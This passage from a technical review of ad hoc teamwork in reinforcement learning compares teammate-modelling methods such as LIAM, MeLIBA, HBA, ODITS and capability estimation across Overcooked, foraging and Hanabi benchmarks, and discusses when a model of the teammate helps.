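An agent may not need a separate teammate model. A policy with memory can be trained to maximise its average reward with a random teammate in each game, which is also MeLIBA's goal. The best possible policy for this goal acts like a perfect Bayesian planner whose prior is the training population. Training therefore favours a memory that holds whatever information about the teammate improves the agent's choices, even if the network isn't trained to predict anything.

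Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found evidence of this in Overcooked. Their "blind" agents had no component for modelling partners and learned only from their own limited observations and the reward. The agents were tested with six new partners in each of five kitchens. Those that had trained with partners of varied ability averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for agents that had trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. The higher score after training with varied partners shows the benefit of that variety. The effect of removing memory is harder to interpret, because an agent with such a limited view probably also needs memory to keep track of the kitchen.

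If the training population is the prior, choosing it matters as much as choosing the list of types in HBA. *JaxAHT* describes several ways to build a population. One of them, Fictitious Co-Play, uses policies saved at several stages of separate self-play runs, so its population contains only conventions that self-play finds.

BRDiv looks for teammates that need different responses. It tests each teammate's best response with all the others. Matched pairs should score well and mismatched pairs badly. In the lever game, a teammate that always pulls lever 4 and one that always pulls lever 7 meet this criterion. Unfortunately, a teammate that stops cooperating as soon as it detects an unfamiliar partner also meets it.

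CoMeDi tries to prevent this kind of sabotage. Each new teammate has to play well with a copy of itself and badly with earlier teammates, but it must also play well from situations that arise when two conventions are mixed. A teammate that gives up after an unfamiliar start fails the last requirement.

ROTATE creates teammates with whom the current agent does much worse than a best response would. The agent practises with all the teammates created so far, so that it doesn't train only against its latest weakness.

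With any method, a teammate unlike any in the training population causes the same problem as a type missing from HBA's list. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning reduce the need for a population by discouraging arbitrary conventions.

### When does a teammate model help?

*JaxAHT* compared these approaches unusually carefully. Its five tasks were foraging on a 7×7 and a 12×12 grid, two Overcooked kitchens called Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and Mini Hanabi, with three colours and three ranks. Methods that create their own teammates had 195 million steps of play in total for making the teammates and training the agent. In a separate comparison, agents given a ready-made population had 30 million steps each. Both budgets doubled in Coordination Ring, where learning was slower.

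For most methods and tasks, the benchmark first tried 140 combinations of settings and chose the best one using a separate group of teammates, so no method's settings were tuned on the test teammates. This mattered because the same method could do well or badly depending on its settings.

The test teammates included hand-written policies, such as a cook that only fetches onions, and policies trained by several algorithms. Overcooked also included models that imitated people, and foraging included a human-like policy built from 1,299 games played by 180 people. Some of the trained teammates were generated with BRDiv and CoMeDi. Their inclusion may have favoured agents that had practised with populations made by the same methods.

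One comparison tested three agents with populations from Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi: LIAM, MeLIBA and a plain agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All three had a memory. The results, averaged over the test teammates, depended on the game:

- In foraging, the three agents did about equally well.
- In Overcooked, MeLIBA did substantially better than the other two, and LIAM beat the plain agent in Cramped Room.
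- In Mini Hanabi, both LIAM and MeLIBA did markedly worse than the plain agent.

The suggested explanation is that Overcooked gives the cooks complementary roles. The agent has to do whichever job its teammate doesn't, such as delivering the soup when the teammate only fetches onions. An explicit model of the teammate may help the agent learn these different responses. In the other games, the plain agent's memory may already hold all the information it needs, and the additional training goal could interfere with learning.

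This explanation is plausible for foraging but less convincing for Hanabi, where the best response also depends heavily on the partner's convention. Muglich and colleagues found that a belief model improved scores in full Hanabi, although they trained it separately to predict the agent's own cards. It is also unclear how the training goals would conflict, because in the original LIAM the reward doesn't train the encoder, so the two goals never train the same parameters. The policy may still have trouble learning from a vector whose meaning keeps changing while the encoder trains. Varying the role structure within a single game would have tested the explanation more directly, but the benchmark didn't do this.

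ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest methods of building populations overall, and each came first in at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play's good result is surprising because researchers developed many of the later methods to overcome its limits. Earlier comparisons may have given the newer methods more training or better settings. Methods that first build a fixed population did notably worse on the larger foraging grid than on the smaller one, despite large total budgets.

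*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* varied how much the agent could see of its teammate's goals, which gives a clearer idea of when a teammate model is useful. In its version of foraging, each player wants only some kinds of fruit, some items take two players to collect, and the agent sees a cue to what its teammate wants. An agent called GRILL learns how to pursue goals by imitating other players, then uses reinforcement learning to learn which goal to choose. A second version of GRILL adds a teammate model almost identical to LIAM's.

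The model raised the average reward by 5.5% with a clear cue, 95.2% with a very noisy cue, and 142.6% with no cue. In an easier task, where players walked to a corner or the centre of a grid, the model made no visible difference, probably because a teammate's movements already reveal its goal.

A teammate model therefore seems to help most when the agent needs information it can't see directly. But the agent without the model chose its goal from the current observation alone, while the model had a memory, so some of the gain may come just from remembering what the teammate did. The plain agent in *JaxAHT* also had a memory, which may be one reason the models added less there.

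### A direct comparison with types

*JaxAHT* doesn't include HBA, PLASTIC or any other method that calculates a posterior over explicit types. It compares learned agents with each other, so it can't show whether any of them beats Bayesian updating. Its foraging tests would suit HBA well, because many of the teammates follow simple rules, such as heading for the nearest food, that a designer could have written down as types.

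Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability*, did compare their agent, ODITS, with type-based methods. ODITS learns a vector that describes how the team is currently working together. In training, one encoder calculates the vector from the full state and the teammates' actions, while a second learns to estimate it from the agent's own latest observations, action and reward. During play, the agent uses only the second encoder.

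Gu and colleagues tested ODITS against PLASTIC; ConvCPD, which looks for changes of type; and AATEAM, which uses a neural network to infer types. The 15 teammate policies came from five learning algorithms. All the agents trained with eight of these policies, which also served as the types, and then played with the other seven. The tests used three team sizes in each of two games, a version of predator-prey and Save the City, where players complete buildings and put out fires. ODITS did best in both games. Its performance dropped when the researchers replaced its vector with random numbers, so the vector contained useful information.

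The comparison put the type-based methods at a disadvantage because they assume that the agent sees the whole game. In this experiment the agent saw only the cells around it, so these methods had to treat a partial view as the full state, whereas ODITS was designed for a partial view. A fairer baseline would have calculated how probable the agent's own observations were under each type, as ATPO does. ODITS also used a different learning method from the baselines, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of replacing a list of types with a vector.

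In Save the City, a single policy trained with all eight teammates also beat the three type-based methods. One player can complete a building alone there, so identifying the teammate may matter little. In predator-prey, where a capture takes two predators, the type-based methods did better than the single policy. As in the benchmark, an agent gains more from identifying its teammate when the best action varies more between teammates.

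### Adapting from one game to the next

LIAM and MeLIBA adapt within a single game. In-context reinforcement learning aims to adapt over many games with the same teammate, using a large network that reads the record of earlier games and improves without changing its parameters. One method, Algorithm Distillation, trains the network on records of another agent learning to play with a teammate, from its first random attempts to skilled play. The network learns to predict the next action in each record, so with a new teammate it should improve as the recorded agent did. Another method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, learns to predict an expert's action from examples of earlier play.

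*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tested both in OvercookedV2. The training data contained about 150 million steps of play, selected from 1.2 billion, with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning. All the test teammates followed hand-written rules, which made the change from training to testing deliberately large. The table shows average rewards and includes AMAGO, a third method that trains the network to maximise reward directly:

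| Agent | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

The trained agents did no better overall than one that acted at random, and they barely improved over 100 games with the same teammate. Larger networks helped only modestly, and longer records didn't help consistently.

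The averages can mislead, because much of the reward had little to do with the agent. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable kind of teammate earned between 35 and 40 points with any partner, even one that acted at random. The two least capable kinds earned nothing with either of the first two trained agents in those kitchens, and raw scores can't show whether a better partner could have earned more with them. The failure is clearer in one wide kitchen, where random actions averaged 0, Algorithm Distillation averaged −7.9, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer averaged −15.9.

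The proposed explanation is that the networks fail to do the Bayesian inference needed to identify the teammate. That may be right, but flat scores alone can't establish it, because they could also come from an agent that identifies its teammate correctly but doesn't know how to respond.

### Explicit beliefs about abilities and skills

Some recent methods keep an explicit belief, but about something more general than a complete policy. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a partner can do. A household robot that learns someone can't reach the bedroom can use this knowledge in every later chore, whereas a learned response to one task may be useless in the next.

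Their method, CE-CM, describes a partner by a list of abilities, each present or absent. After each task, it draws 500 possible lists from a prior, plans how the team would have acted with each and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what really happened. The belief in an ability is then

kept lists that include the ability / all kept lists.

If 40 of 50 kept lists include "can deliver dishes", the agent is 80% confident that its partner can deliver dishes. This approximates Bayesian updating by checking for a close match instead of calculating a likelihood.

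In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the agent's estimates were almost completely correct after five tasks. Its simulated human partner could overrule its actions, and the share of actions overruled fell from about 75% to under 30% with one kind of partner and under 5% with another. In Overcooked, with ten abilities, the agent still got about two abilities wrong after five tasks. It assigned its partner fewer impossible actions, but two of the three kinds of partner overruled it about as often as before. A cook's abilities don't determine which of several equally good plans the cook will follow.

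Tisnikar and colleagues then applied the method to 225 recorded games in which 15 people played with some abilities removed. People often departed from the single plan that CE-CM expected, so it typically kept fewer than ten lists per task. A second version compares each game with up to 50 varied plans and keeps a list if any of them is close. The table shows the average share of abilities that each version got wrong:

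| Partner's restriction | One plan per list | Up to 50 plans per list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can't handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Can't cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Can't handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The second version is much better, but under the first and third restrictions its error is almost the same as that of an agent that assumes its partner can do everything. Those restrictions each remove three of the ten abilities, so that agent's error would be 0.30.

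Goel and colleagues also found no clear rise in the team's reward when they combined a belief about the partner's skill with a language-model planner. In both studies, turning a better belief into better teamwork was the harder problem.

Language models may still need help forming beliefs about their partners, since they often misjudged them in *Observe, Share, or Predict?* and in Hayler and colleagues' tests. But some of the programs that newer models wrote for Chirra and colleagues check the partner's convention without using a posterior over partner types listed by the experimenters.

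### Data, speed and visible uncertainty

The approaches differ greatly in what they require before play and in what a person can learn from them afterwards. The experiments used different games and teammates, so their adaptation times can only be compared roughly.

| Approach | Needed before play | Adaptation during play | What a person can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HBA | Written or generated types | Often 3 to 5 rounds in simple games, if the true type is listed | Probability of each type |
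| PLASTIC-Policy in soccer | 100,000 practice games with each team | Correct team most probable 90% of the time after 5 games | Probability of each past team |
| LIAM and MeLIBA in *JaxAHT* | A population and 30 to 60 million steps | Within one game | A vector, or a distribution over vectors |
| In-context learning | About 150 million recorded steps | Almost none over 100 games | Probabilities of the agent's own actions |
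| Capability estimation | A planner and a list of abilities | About 5 tasks in the simulated household | Probability of each ability |
| Programs by language models | The rules and two hours of work | Depends on the program | The program itself |

Learned models need far more training, but training has become faster. *JaxAHT* reports that 300 training runs of LIAM take about two hours on a single graphics processor with the new software, but would take more than eight days with the older version. Once trained, a learned agent can also choose its actions quickly, while HBA has to simulate possible futures at every step and CE-CM has to plan for hundreds of possible partners after every task.

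Explicit methods are easier to extend because a designer can add a new type of teammate to HBA's list without changing the others. A learned agent usually needs more training, which may change how it responds to familiar teammates. Neither approach is reliable with a teammate nobody anticipated. HBA may assign high probability to the wrong type, and an encoder may produce a vector that the policy hasn't learned to respond to.

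A wrong belief is easier to notice when the belief has a clear meaning. A person can compare "90% greedy predator" with what the teammate is doing, but a single number in a LIAM vector means nothing by itself. MeLIBA reports how spread out its belief is, but training adjusts this spread only for teammates from the training population, so a narrow distribution may not be good evidence that its belief about a stranger is correct.

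A learned model can still be checked. LIAM's decoder predicts the probability of each teammate action, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's hypothesis test needs. A designer who kept the decoder after training could therefore run the test during play, if the agent can see its teammate's actions.
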